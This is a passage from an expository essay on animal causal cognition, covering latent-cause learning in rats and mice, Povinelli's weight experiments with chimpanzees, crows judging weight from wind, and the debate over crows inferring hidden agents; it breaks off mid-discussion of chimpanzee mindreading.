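Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv explain this by proposing that the animal assigns its experiences to latent causes. Suppose a rat has often heard a tone and then received a shock. One day the tone comes without a shock. The rat can treat this as an unusual result of the same latent cause or as a result of a new one. In their model, an old cause is more probable the more experiences the rat has already assigned to it, and there is always a small chance of a new one. The rat combines these probabilities with how well each cause would explain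 what just happened.

If shocks stop abruptly after many trials, the old cause is a poor explanation for the change, and a new cause becomes likely. The rat then learns that the new cause is harmless but keeps what it learned about the old one, so its fear can come back when something suggests that the old cause is active again. If shocks gradually become rarer, each change is less surprising, so the rat should be more likely to revise what it expects of the old cause. Gershman, Niv and colleagues tested this in 2013 and found, as they had predicted, that fear returned less in rats whose shocks had gradually become rarer than in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly.

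A forager often has to infer a hidden state too. Suppose a feeding site is equally likely to be in a rich state, in which a search finds food 80% of the time, or a poor state, in which it finds food 20% of the time. The site stays in the same state, and three searches in a row fail. The chance of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 in the poor state and 0.2³ = 0.008 in the rich one, so

P(poor | three failures) = (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.008) ≈ 0.98

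The probability of the poor state rises from 50% to 80% after one failure, 94% after two and 98% after three.

In a study published in 2020, Pietro Vertechi, Zachary Mainen and colleagues tested whether mice make inferences of this kind. Mice could search for water at two sites, only one of which was active at a time. Searching the active site sometimes failed, and the other site could become active without any signal. A reward proved that the site was active at that moment, however many rewards had come before. A mouse that inferred the hidden state should therefore count only the failures since its last reward.

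A mouse that kept a running average would behave differently. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting expectation of zero, its expectation would rise to 0.36 after two rewards in a row and 0.89 after ten. Three failures would then lower these to 0.18 and 0.46, so the mouse should wait longer at a site that has rewarded it more often. Early in training, the mice behaved rather like this. With experience, they came to rely on the number of failures since the last reward. When the researchers switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice went back to their earlier, simpler strategy. People also learned to infer the hidden state, more than ten times as fast as the mice.

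### A concept or a statistical pattern?

In *Can Rats Reason?*, Savanah regards inferential reasoning as implying concepts. If so, a mouse that infers which site is active must have some concept of the site's state. But a mouse could behave the same way by leaving after a certain number of failures in a row and restarting the count after any reward. Its internal count of failures would be perfectly correlated with the probability that the site was inactive, and would guide the mouse equally well. The experiment shows that experienced mice do not just average their rewards, but it does not show whether their brains represent a state of the site or a number of failures.

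Experimenters could use a new kind of evidence to test whether a mouse represents a site as active or inactive, or only counts its own failures there. Suppose a mouse that had just failed three times at a site saw another mouse drink there. If it only counted its own failures, it would still leave, but if it represented the site as active or inactive, it might stay, and could also use what it had seen to decide where to go the next day. Doing both would be better evidence of a concept, because the mouse would be using the same representation for several purposes. The same question arises about latent variables in AI models.

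Even if a mouse represents the state of the site, it may not represent that state as a *cause*. In the latent-cause models in this section, a "cause" is whatever groups certain experiences together. Suppose a rat assigns the light, tone and food from the worked example to one latent cause. When it hears the tone, it infers that this latent cause is active and expects food. If it does only this, it will make the same inference after producing the tone itself, and will expect food with a probability of 1 when the correct probability is 0.2. To avoid this error, it would have to recognise that its own action had produced the tone, so the tone was not evidence of the latent cause.

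An animal can infer a hidden state well without meeting the interventionist standard for representing a cause. It might be sensitive only to a statistical pattern, or it might have a concept of the hidden state without representing it as something that makes other things happen. An animal could also meet the interventionist standard without any idea of the mechanism. This is one reason some philosophers describe causal cognition along several dimensions instead of treating it as a single ability.

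### What would have happened

Someone who knows that P(food | do(tone)) is 0.2 can predict the result of an action. Thinking about what *would have happened* on a particular occasion takes more than this. Suppose the rat in the worked example presses the lever while the light is hidden from it. The tone sounds, and no food comes. Would food have come if the rat had not pressed the lever?

Before the trial, the chance of food was 0.2 whether or not the rat pressed. After the trial, the rat knows that no food came, so the light must have been off. Pressing the lever does not affect the light, so if the rat had done nothing, the light would still have been off and the chance of food would have been 0, not 0.2. To work this out, the rat would have to use what happened to infer the hidden cause, keep that cause fixed, and imagine a different action.

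Planning for more than one possible future is a different ability. In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees were more likely to protect two pieces of food when they could not tell which one a person would try to steal than when they could. The chimpanzees may have represented two possibilities, but both were still open, so they did not have to think about something that could no longer happen.

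In a 2009 experiment on missed opportunities, Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt let monkeys choose among several targets and then showed them the rewards the other targets would have given. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps to adjust behaviour, responded to the missed rewards, and the monkeys took those rewards into account in later choices. But the monkeys could see the missed rewards, so they did not need to imagine them.

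In 2014, Adam Steiner and David Redish published a study of something like regret in rats. The rats ran around a track with four feeding sites. At each site, a tone indicated how long they would have to wait for food, and they could wait or move on. Sometimes a rat skipped a short wait and then found a long one at the next site. When this happened, the rat often looked back towards the site it had just left, and activity in two brain regions resembled the usual activity on entering that site. The rat was also more likely to accept the long wait. These signs were weaker when a rat met the same long wait without first skipping a short one.

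This is better evidence of counterfactual thought than the monkey experiment, because the rats could not see the food they had missed. They seem to have represented a choice they had not made. But they had already learned from the tone how long the wait at the earlier site would be, so they could have remembered that offer and compared it with the new one. They did not have to use a hidden cause to work out what they had missed, as the rat with the lever would have to do to know that no food would have come if it had left the lever alone.

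## Do animals understand unobservable physical causes such as weight?

Weight is never visible, unlike the hidden causes in the rat experiments, which were lights and food that a rat can see at other times. The American psychologist Daniel Povinelli has argued for more than twenty years that chimpanzees learn how things move and how hard they are to lift, but may never think of weight as the cause.

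### Povinelli's hypothesis

Povinelli set out this view in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), a book of experiments on how seven chimpanzees used tools. He proposed that chimpanzees and people perceive the same objects and learn the same regularities in how those objects behave, but that perhaps only people explain these regularities by things nobody can perceive, such as gravity and force.

Under this hypothesis, chimpanzees can still be quite intelligent. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, describes how Candy, one of the seven, used a coconut to crush a mango. She remembers what the coconut can do even after a squabble distracts her. Her knowledge is also fairly general. A chimpanzee that can crack a pecan can also crack a walnut, and one that can pull in a red apple with a stick can pull in a green apple with a thicker stick. Povinelli calls such representations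 abstract, but doubts that Candy represents a force that passes from the coconut to the mango.

In 2008 Povinelli, Derek Penn and Keith Holyoak restated the hypothesis as a claim about the form of animal thought. In their view, animals represent first-order relations between things they can perceive, as when a chimpanzee represents one jug as harder to lift than another. But animals lack higher-order relational representations, which can unite cases that look different. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *In Search of Balance*, gives the example of chemistry, which explains burning, rusting and metabolism as forms of oxidation. People use weight in a similar way, to explain why a box is hard to drag, why a cushion sags and why one end of a beam goes down.

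Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks*, list three abilities that depend on higher-order representations: distinguishing a role from whatever fills it, representing structures such as hierarchies, and recognising that some relations imply others, whatever the subject. An example of the third is inferring that a melon is heavier than a plum, without lifting them, from knowing that the melon is heavier than an orange and the orange is heavier than the plum.

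To test the restated hypothesis, Povinelli looks for transfer between weight problems that look different. Suppose a chimpanzee learns to put heavy jugs in one bin and light jugs in another. If it represents the jugs as heavy or light, this training should help when it needs something heavy to knock an apple off a ledge. If it has only linked a feeling of effort with a bin, it will have to learn the new task from scratch. Wild chimpanzees choose stone hammers by weight, but Povinelli does not find this convincing, because they could do it by remembering how hard the stones were to lift.

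### World without Weight

Povinelli and his colleagues reported over thirty experiments on weight in *World without Weight* (2012). The seven chimpanzees had grown up together, without adults, at a research centre in Louisiana. According to Buckner's review of the book, they were good at tasks they could do by feel. They adjusted their force to an object's size before lifting it. When the experimenters secretly made an object lighter between trials, the chimpanzees lifted it with too much force, so they must have expected it to be harder to lift.

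The chimpanzees could also learn to sort objects by the effort needed to lift them, but some learned very slowly. In one sorting task, the successful chimpanzees needed between 390 and 1,562 trials to reach the required standard, and another chimpanzee had not reached it after 2,422.

When the chimpanzees had to choose a bin before lifting the object, their performance dropped to chance. Three of them eventually learned to choose by colour, which indicated whether an object was heavy or light. In another experiment, the chimpanzees learned the weights of differently coloured objects by playing with them. If they had understood colour as a sign of weight, they should have been able to sort these objects by colour. They showed no evidence of this, and Povinelli concluded that they had linked colours directly with bins. Buckner replies that this link was enough to solve the earlier task, so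 the chimpanzees had no reason to sort by weight.

Other experiments tested whether the chimpanzees understood how weight affects other objects. In one, they had to roll a heavy ball down a ramp to dislodge an apple, which a light ball could not do. They eventually solved most of these problems, but they learned too slowly to meet Povinelli's standard or failed when the problem changed, for instance when a screen hid the collision. They did have some understanding of balance, support and how objects bend or sag under a load. Povinelli regards these as separate abilities that can look like a concept of weight.

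Some failures may have had little to do with weight. In one experiment, the chimpanzees watched three people push and pull a heavy box across the floor with great effort. They then had to choose a box they could move alone to get the food on top of it. All but one chose the heavy box on the first trial. But the chimpanzees had hooted and hollered throughout the demonstration, and Buckner suggests they may have thought the people were fighting over the box.

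An animal can also fail because it misunderstands the task, is distracted or isn't motivated. Povinelli tries to deal with this by running many versions of each task, because it would be hard to believe that each failure had a different excuse. But the same chimpanzees took part throughout, so anything unusual about them could have affected all the results. They had no adults to learn from, and their keepers fed them at the end of the day regardless of how they had done. Children pass several of the same tests by the age of five, so the tests are not impossibly hard, but children that age have spent years hearing people talk about heavy things.

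### The grape and the lead weight

In Hanus and Call's balance-beam experiment, chimpanzees preferred the lower cup from the first trial, which seems to count directly against Povinelli. Povinelli suggested that chimpanzees learn that things move downward when dropped, and so look for food below where someone released it. His team tested this by putting a grape in one cup and a lead weight in the other. The lead made its cup sink, leaving the grape in the upper cup. The chimpanzees kept preferring the lower cup through sixteen trials, although they repeatedly found lead in it.

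Buckner thinks this result is ambiguous. In all the chimpanzees' earlier trials, only one cup had contained anything, and during the test they never saw that both cups were full. They may have assumed that there was still only one object. If so, they had reason to open only the lower cup, and finding lead in it would not have shown them their mistake. To choose correctly, a chimpanzee had to realise that there were two objects, work out that the lead was heavier than the grape, and look in the cup that had not sunk. Even a chimpanzee that understood weight quite well might not manage this in sixteen trials.

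Povinelli also needed to explain why the chimpanzees lost their preference when the experimenter pushed a cup down by hand. He argued that the comparison was unfair because the experimenter had waited four seconds before pushing. The psychologist Albert Michotte had found that people see one event as causing another only if the delay between them is very short, and Povinelli put the limit at a quarter of a second. Buckner replies that this kind of perception usually requires visible contact too. The chimpanzees had not seen the food touch the cup when its weight moved the beam, so they could not have *seen* the food cause the movement in the original version either.

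It is also unclear whether other primates perceive causes as people do. Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, used displays in which one shape seems to set another moving. The baboons could tell these displays apart but, unlike human adults, did not learn categories more easily when these were based on causality.

Chimpanzees also treat weight differently from an arbitrary cue. *Great Apes' Causal Cognition in the Physical Domain* (Hanus, 2009) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to find the one bottle that contained juice among five of the same shape and size. They readily found it when it differed in weight, but did not learn to find it when it differed in colour. Hanus and Call published the experiment in *Chimpanzee problem-solving* (2011) and concluded that chimpanzees rely partly on "structural abstraction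 about their physical environment". Schrauf and Call found a similar contrast in *Great apes use weight as a cue to find hidden food* (2011). When a visual pattern, rather than weight, indicated the food, only one of nine inexperienced apes solved the task.

Povinelli and Henley accept that apes learn more easily from weight than from colour. They attribute this to the apes' evolutionary history and long experience of lifting food, which could make effort an especially noticeable cue. This seems enough to explain the result here, because the apes could feel the weight and only had to infer what was inside. In Hanus and Call's beam experiment, the chimpanzees could not feel the weight, so that experiment is still better evidence that they can think of weight as a hidden cause.

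### Evidence from sounds and breadsticks

Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, tested whether children and chimpanzees could use a sound to work out what had happened out of sight. An experimenter dropped a ball containing a reward into an opaque forked tube that led to two boxes. A metallic sound meant the reward was in one box, and a wooden sound meant it was in the other. In the causal condition, the sound followed the drop, as if the ball had hit the box. In the arbitrary condition, the sound came before the drop, so the ball could not have caused it. In both conditions, a hidden mechanism produced the sounds, which predicted the reward's location equally well.

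There were 129 children, who each had 20 trials. The chimpanzees first took the causal version and did no better than chance, so Civelek and colleagues replaced the painted boxes with ones that looked like metal and wood. The table gives the children's median scores with the painted boxes and the chimpanzees' mean scores with the new ones:

| | Sound after the drop | Sound before the drop |
|---|---|---|
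| Three-year-olds | 45% | 50% |
| Four-year-olds | 62% | 50% |
| Five-year-olds | 55% | 48% |
| Six-year-olds | 60% | 60% |
| Chimpanzees | 52% | 53% |

Four-year-olds did better than chance only when the ball could have caused the sound. A third of those who explained their choices in this condition mentioned the different sounds or materials, but none did in the other condition. Six-year-olds succeeded in both conditions, perhaps because they could treat even an arbitrary sound as a symbol for a box.

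The four-year-olds might have done better in the causal condition because the useful sound came closer to their choice, which makes an association easier to learn. To test this, Civelek and colleagues played recorded sounds in the two orders to 40 other children, without dropping a ball. These children scored 61% and 62%, so timing probably doesn't explain the earlier difference.

The chimpanzees' failure is harder to interpret. They also scored at chance in a simpler task without the tube, in which an experimenter shook the ball in a metal or wooden box behind a barrier. One chimpanzee eventually passed. The rest may have been unable to infer the hidden event, or may have had trouble learning to tell the sounds apart. In Call's earlier experiment with rattling cups, apes only had to distinguish a sound from silence.

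Three-year-olds also failed the shaken-box task when the experimenter asked, "Which box do you want to open?" Another group scored 67% when asked, "Which box did I shake?" The new question did not reveal which box contained the reward, but it may have led them to think about what had made the sound. The difference between the two groups was not statistically convincing, but three-year-olds can evidently match the sounds to the boxes under some conditions. Chimpanzees might also have an ability that this task did not bring out, but researchers cannot help them show it by rephrasing the question.

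Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, used movement instead of sound. They showed twelve apes two breadsticks, one with a piece missing from the middle. Covers hid the middles of both, and the experimenter slid one end of each back and forth. If the breadstick was intact, the other end moved too.

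In the first of ten experiments, only one ape chose the intact breadstick more often than chance. Schubiger and colleagues conclude from the whole series that orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring whether a breadstick is broken. An ape that did so would be reasoning about a hidden connection between the two ends. But the apes had seen whole and broken breadsticks before, so the task did not require them to reason about anything that can never be seen.

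### Crows, kea and the wind

New Caledonian crows may be able to judge an object's weight without touching it. Povinelli's chimpanzees watched people struggle with heavy boxes and heard heavy and light objects fall behind a screen, but did not seem to work out which objects were heavy. In *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements in a breeze*, Jelbert, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested whether crows could work out an object's weight by watching how it moved in the wind.

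Researchers trained twelve wild-caught crows to drop objects into a tube in return for meat. Six crows received meat only for heavy objects, and six only for light ones. Each crow then saw two new objects on strings in front of an electric fan. When the fan was on, the light object blew around and the heavy one stayed still. When the fan was off, neither object moved. The researchers then took the objects off the strings and let the crow choose between them.

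The crows touched the correct object first in 35 of 48 tests (73%) after seeing the objects with the fan on, but in only 23 of 48 (48%) after seeing them with it off. In their first test with the fan on, eleven of the twelve chose correctly, so they did not have to learn the connection during the experiment. Half the crows had to choose the object that had stayed still, so they weren't simply attracted to moving objects. Jelbert and colleagues argue that the crows must have inferred a single property that affected both how an object moved in the wind and whether it would earn them meat.

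Henley (2020), in *Do New Caledonian Crows Represent &lt;weight&gt;?*, replies that the crows could have relied on a connection they had already learned between how objects move in the wind and how hard they are to lift. Wild crows handle leaves, twigs and nuts and see the wind move them, so they have many chances to learn that things that blow around are easy to lift. A crow that saw an object stay still could then expect it to be hard to lift, and choose it because hard-to-lift objects had earned it meat. Nobody would have been surprised by the crows' success if they had pulled on the strings before choosing, and Henley thinks their past experience could have given them much the same information. In a note to Henley's paper, Povinelli says his team had expected birds to be good at judging effort, because carrying things in flight takes so much energy.

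Even on Henley's account, the crows used what they saw to predict how an untouched object would feel, and chose based on that prediction. This is more flexible than a fixed response to movement. But a crow could represent how hard an object would be to lift, which is only one effect of weight, without thinking that the object's weight kept it still in the wind. Jelbert and colleagues themselves say that the crows may have understood only how easily things can be moved, and might not expect heavy objects to sink.

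Experimenters could test this by pinning a light object in front of the fan and letting the crow see the pin. If the crow treated every motionless object as hard to lift, it would treat this one as heavy too. If it thought of weight as one possible reason an object stays still, it could recognise that the pin already explained why this one didn't move. Hanus and Call used the same reasoning when they pushed a cup down by hand.

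Crows don't always take weight into account. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* reports that they ignored it when they spontaneously dropped stones onto a platform that had to collapse to release food. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows in such experiments may not understand the apparatus.

The ability may not be widespread among intelligent birds. Temeroli, Jelbert and Lambert (2024), in *Do kea parrots infer the weight of objects from their movement in a breeze?*, repeated the fan experiment with eight kea, a parrot species from New Zealand. The birds touched the correct object first in 24 of 48 tests with the fan on and 19 of 48 with it off. They dropped the wrong object into the box in only five of 480 trials, so they had learned which weight earned a reward, but they seemed to need to handle the objects first.

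The kea had less time than the crows to watch the objects, and waited slightly longer before choosing. They also like to explore new things by touch, so they may have had little reason to study objects they could soon pick up. If Henley is right, they may have paid less attention to the wind in the past. They lived in an outdoor aviary, where they could see the wind move things, so exposure to wind is apparently not enough to produce the crows' behaviour.

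### Ropes and force

Povinelli and Henley's rope experiment was about force. The same seven chimpanzees, by then about twenty years old, had to pull in a block with food and an upright peg on it. In some trials, the experimenter placed a loop of rope around the peg. In others, he draped an untied rope around it, with both ends in front of the chimpanzee. Pulling one side of the loop would bring the block closer, but pulling one end of the untied rope would usually just drag the rope off the peg. A chimpanzee that understood how pulling a rope moves a block should have known to hold both ends of the untied rope.

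The chimpanzees always succeeded with the loop. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial, one on the second and five on the fourth. As they learned to grasp both ends of the untied rope, most also began to grasp both sides of the loop, which was unnecessary. Povinelli and Henley think the chimpanzees needed to learn only that pulling one length often failed and pulling two worked. They argue that no further variant of such tasks could settle the matter.

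The early failures support this explanation, because the chimpanzees used ropes every day and had watched the experimenter put the untied rope in place. Their later handling of the loop is weaker evidence. Holding both sides made the block easier to pull, so they may have had a good reason to do it even if they understood the difference between the two ropes.

Povinelli and Henley also warn against drawing conclusions from how quickly an animal learns. A chimpanzee can learn several things during a single pull, so the number of trials may not measure how much experience it needed. For the same reason, the hundreds of trials that some chimpanzees in *World without Weight* needed to learn to sort objects by weight are only weak evidence that they lacked a concept of weight.

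### Partial understanding

Buckner objects mainly to Povinelli's standard, which requires a concept of weight to be abstract enough to work across all sorts of problems, however different they look. He argues that Povinelli never shows why a concept of weight must be this abstract, and that Povinelli's opponents never claimed that chimpanzees had such a concept.

Even adult humans may not meet the standard. In a 2007 study by Landy and Goldstone, students who were good at algebra judged whether equations were valid. Irrelevant details, such as the spacing between symbols and the letters used for variables, affected their answers. If a concept must be completely independent of appearances, these students apparently had no concept of equivalence. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli concede that people only approximate the kind of mind they describe.

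This concession is compatible with Povinelli's hypothesis, because people could fall short of the ideal and still apply what they know about weight far more widely than chimpanzees do. But if a concept does not require perfect transfer, failing one task cannot show that a chimpanzee lacks a concept of weight. Povinelli would need to say how much transfer is enough and show that chimpanzees fall below that level.

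Buckner thinks an animal can partly understand weight. He notes that biologists describe how the noses of elephants, tapirs and elephant shrews are alike and how they differ, without dividing into camps over which ones are genuine trunks. He would like psychologists to approach weight in a similar way and to study the mistakes that different species make, including people's mistakes about how objects move.

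This is a sensible way to compare species, but "partial understanding" could mean two things. A chimpanzee might use one representation of heaviness for several purposes, such as lifting boxes and choosing cups on a beam. Or it might have a separate skill for each task, with no shared representation of weight. Only a shared representation would be reusable like a concept. Buckner's list of what chimpanzees can do is consistent with both possibilities.

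To tell them apart, experimenters could test whether a chimpanzee uses what it learns in one task to solve another. Suppose it saw two closed boxes on a balance beam but never lifted them, and then needed something heavy to hold down a lid. If it chose the box that had tipped the beam, this would suggest that it used the same representation in both tasks. It might still not know that weight affects whether things float, or why heavy things fall.

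## Do crows infer an unseen agent?

Some hidden causes, such as weight, can't be seen at all, while others are only out of sight, such as a person who throws a ball over a fence. Anyone who sees the ball land will assume that somebody is on the other side. The idea for testing whether crows make this inference came from research on babies.

### Infants and the flying beanbag

In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) threw a red beanbag over a low wall onto a small stage while infants watched. The infants could not see who threw it. The researchers repeated the throw from the same side until the infants had largely lost interest or had seen it ten times. In the test, a human arm came onto the stage after the beanbag had landed, either from the same side as the beanbag or from the opposite side.

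Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. A group of 20 twelve-month-olds looked for 8.1 seconds on average when the arm came from the side opposite to where the beanbag had come from, and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Another 20 saw a toy train instead of an arm, and looked for about the same time whichever side it came from (7.7 and 7.6 seconds). So the infants seem to have expected a person where the beanbag had come from, but not a train.

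The researchers then replaced the beanbag with a furry puppet that had legs and googly eyes. Sixteen twelve-month-olds first watched the puppet jump across the stage, apparently by itself. This time, the infants did not look significantly longer when the arm came from the opposite side, which makes sense if they thought the puppet could get over the wall without help. However, the difference between the beanbag and puppet results was significant only on a one-tailed test, which covers only differences in the predicted direction.

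Forty ten-month-olds also looked longer at the arm when it came from the side opposite the beanbag (10.5 seconds versus 8.4). Half had handled the beanbag beforehand and half had only seen it lying still, but this made no difference, so they had not just learned to link this beanbag with hands during the session. They may still have learned at home that toys fly when people throw them.

A follow-up, *Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007), found that infants of nine and a half months used the position of a hand, or of a puppet they had never seen before, to predict an object's motion. They did not use the position of a toy train. So their expectations extend beyond hands, and they seem to have a broader category of things that can make other things move.

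### A stick that pokes out of a hide

The eight crows in *New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (Taylor, Miller and Gray, 2012) had learned to use a stick to get food out of a box on a table. The box stood next to a hide, a screened-off area large enough for a person, with a hole facing the table. The crows had a reason to care about what was in the hide, because when a stick came through the hole, it poked towards the place where a feeding crow would put its head.

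Each crow first had three trials in which it saw a person enter the hide. A second person stood in the corner, which kept the crow away from the table. The stick poked out 15 times, the first person came out of the hide, and both people left. The crow could then go to the food. In the next three trials, only the second person came in, and the crow saw nobody enter the hide. The stick again poked out 15 times, and the second person left. In all six trials, somebody moved the stick by pulling a string.

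Taylor and colleagues measured a crow's caution by how many times per minute it turned from the food to look at the hide (a "hide inspection") and by whether it abandoned the food after starting to probe for it.

If the crows were merely getting used to the stick, they should have inspected the hide less and less. If they thought the person had moved the stick, they should have relaxed after the person left but become wary when the stick moved and nobody came out.

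The crows did become warier when they had seen nobody. They then inspected the hide about seven times a minute, up from about five before the tests, whereas they stayed near five after seeing the person leave. All eight crows inspected the hide more when they had seen nobody. None abandoned the food the first time the stick appeared, but some did in later trials. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes the paper's discussion of these results in *Do crows, like humans, have a concept of “hidden causal agents”?* (2012), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the crows attributed the stick's movement to the person in the hide, and so thought it unlikely to move again once that person had gone.

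The infants had to infer an agent they had never seen, whereas the crows saw the person go into the hide and only had to connect that person with the stick's movement. When the stick moved and nobody had gone in, a crow might have thought that somebody was hiding there. Or it might have had no idea what was moving the stick, and so no reason to think the movement was over. Either would make a crow nervous, so the higher inspection rate does not show that the crows inferred an agent in the trials where they had seen nobody go in.

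### Did the person matter as a cause?

All the crows had the trials with the person first. Dymond, Haselgrove and McGregor (2013), in *Clever crows or unbalanced birds?*, argue that this makes the results impossible to interpret. Animals can become more sensitive to an unpleasant event each time it happens. The crows could also have learned to fear the hide because the stick kept coming out of it. Either way, they would have been warier in the later trials whether or not they had seen anybody. The usual remedy is to give half the animals the two conditions in the opposite order.

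The crow researchers replied that there was clear evidence the crows were getting used to the stick (habituation). The inspection rate stayed low through all three trials with the person, rose when the stick first moved without a person, and then seemed to fall again. Growing sensitivity should have produced a steadier rise.

This is a reasonable answer to the point about sensitivity, but the order of the conditions could still have mattered. After three similar trials, any obvious change might put a crow on its guard. However, the first trial with the person was also a change, since the crows had never seen the stick come out before, and they inspected the hide relatively little on that trial. The conditions also differed in other ways. Dymond and colleagues point out that the crows saw two people in one condition and one in the other. The person working the stick was also inside the hide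 in one condition and outside it in the other, which could have affected how the stick moved.

In *Do crows reason about causes or agents?*, Boogert, Arbilly and colleagues (2013) raised a different problem: the crows might have used the person's departure as a sign that the poking was over. Children can use a school bell in the same way, to tell that a lesson has ended, without thinking that the bell ends it. When nobody came out of the hide, the crows had no such sign and stayed alert. If this is right, a sound that reliably marked the beginning and end of the poking should reassure crows just as well as a person does.

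Boogert and colleagues also suggested that the crows were afraid of the person, not the stick. The crows had seen the stick move while somebody was in the hide, so they might have treated its movement as a sign that a large, unpredictable animal was nearby. Such a crow would expect an unseen person without having to think that the person was moving the stick. To test this, an experimenter could replace the stick with something harmless, such as a blinking light, and see whether the crows still became nervous when nobody came out.

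Taylor, Miller and Gray (2013), in *Reply to Boogert et al*, considered association an unlikely explanation. Their original paper had already argued that association could not easily explain why the crows reacted to an unpleasant new stick in one condition and not in the other. Servick (2012), in *clever crows may grasp hidden causes*, reports Taylor's view that the crows had judged the risk differently in the two situations, rather than simply linking the stick or the person with danger.

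The first trial best supports this reply, because the crows were fairly calm even though they had seen the stick only once and had little chance to learn that a person's departure meant safety. But a critic could combine the objections. Perhaps the crows were only slightly afraid of the stick at first and grew more afraid as it kept appearing, but meanwhile learned that it never moved after the person left. They would then have been calm in all three trials with the person and nervous as soon as that sign of safety was missing. Reversing the order of the trials and replacing the person with a sound would help to test this explanation.

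### A replication with fourteen crows

O’Neill, Linder and colleagues (2021), in *New Caledonian Crows and Hidden Causal Agents Revisited*, ran both kinds of trial. They divided fourteen crows into four groups:

- Four crows had the original conditions in the original order.
- Four had them in the reverse order.
- Two groups of three had the new controls, in different orders. In one pair of conditions, a light blinked instead of the stick moving, with or without a person entering and leaving the hide. In the other, the stick moved either between two recordings of church bells or with no signal at all.

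The researchers used a motor to move the stick, so that nobody could unintentionally move it differently between conditions. They also covered the food with a cloth, which they pulled off from a distance with a string, so they did not need a second person in the room.

The table shows the average number of hide inspections per minute in the first two groups:

| | Person seen leaving | Nobody seen | *p* |
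|---|---|---|---|
| Original order (4 crows) | 8.7 | 11.0 | .12 |
| Reverse order (4 crows) | 7.5 | 9.3 | .42 |
| Both groups (8 crows) | 8.1 | 10.1 | .15 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so O'Neill and colleagues did not reproduce the effect. But across the eight crows, the average difference is about two inspections a minute in the expected direction, roughly the size of the rise in the 2012 study. In the group with the original order, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one inspection fewer to nearly six more when the crows had seen nobody, so it includes both the original effect and no effect. With only four crows in that group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

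The first trials look worse for the original claim. Crows tested in the original order made 11.9 inspections a minute in their first trial with the person and 8.8 in their first trial without one. This difference is not significant either, but it is the reverse of the 2012 result, when the crows were much warier in the first trial without a person.

O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that inspections per minute measure caution well. A crow that looks at the hide six times in 36 seconds has a rate of ten a minute. One that looks five times in 25 seconds has a higher rate, twelve a minute, even though it looked fewer times and got the food sooner. Before the stick had moved at all, individual crows' rates already ranged from zero to twenty a minute.

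The researchers therefore also timed how long each crow took to put its head where the stick would poke. These times did not differ significantly between the two original conditions. Nearly everything the researchers did, including using the harmless light, seemed to make the crows slower than before. Perhaps the crows were wary of any change and did not distinguish between its possible causes.

The controls were meant to explain the effect found in 2012, but the effect did not reappear, so O'Neill and colleagues could not use them to choose between the explanations. A crow that reacts the same way to a stick with bells and a stick without them might be treating the bells as it would treat a person, or it might be that neither the bells nor a person matters to it.

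The two experiments also differed in ways that could have hidden a real ability. When the cloth slid off the food, the crows saw another movement with no visible cause, so they may have expected surprises throughout. The motor may have moved the stick too stiffly for them to connect the movement with a person. They had also lived with people for several years, and those caught when young often approached humans and inspected the hide less. A crow that isn't afraid of people has less reason to check whether someone is hiding nearby.

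For these reasons, O'Neill and colleagues say that their results neither support nor refute the claim that crows reason about hidden agents. They regret not having worked with the original team. If all fourteen of their crows had repeated the 2012 procedure exactly, the experiment would have covered 22 birds, though without the new controls. The evidence for the claim still comes from eight crows, all of which went through the conditions in the same order.

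### From a hidden person to a hidden cause

If a larger experiment found the original effect in both orders and ruled out that the crows were using the person as a signal, it would show that crows can connect an event with somebody they cannot see at the time. But these crows already knew what people were and had watched one walk into the hide. They could expect a familiar kind of agent in a particular place without having a general idea of hidden causes.

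The experiments with infants show a little more, because the infants had not seen anyone go behind the wall and could treat even an unfamiliar puppet as a possible cause of motion. But the infants' expectation was still about agents, not hidden causes in general.

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which the hidden cause is gravity. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned to pull food along a horizontal tube without letting it drop into a trap. They still succeeded when the experimenters removed irrelevant features such as a blue rim, and they also solved a similar problem on a table that looked quite different. But they failed when the tube had two holes, only one of which had a base that would catch the food. They seem to have learned to keep food away from holes without representing what makes it fall. Taylor concludes that there is no evidence that these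 crows reason about unobservable causes such as gravity, but he thinks it is too early to say that they cannot.

He still thinks that associative explanations do not account for all the results with the hide. He proposes testing animals on three versions of one task, in which they would have to infer a hidden object, then a hidden agent or mechanism, and then something unobservable, such as gravity. If an animal passed the first two and failed the third, it probably would not have failed because the apparatus confused it. The third version would be hard to design because researchers cannot remove gravity, whereas in the hide experiment they could compare trials in which the cause had left with trials in which it might still be there.

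## Can a behavioural test separate a hidden-cause concept from a rule about appearances?

Taylor's three-part test would show which kinds of hidden cause an animal can cope with, but not how it does so. An animal might pass every part by following rules about what it sees and hears. Researchers have argued about this possibility most thoroughly in work on mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states (which are also hidden causes) to others.

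### The logical problem

In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while somebody hid food between them. The subordinate then got a head start. It went for the food more readily when it alone had watched the hiding than when the dominant had watched too.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, point out that there are two ways to explain this. The subordinate may have thought about what the dominant saw:

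dominant faced the food → dominant saw the food → dominant will go for the food

Or it may have thought only about what the dominant did and would do:

dominant faced the food → dominant will go for the food

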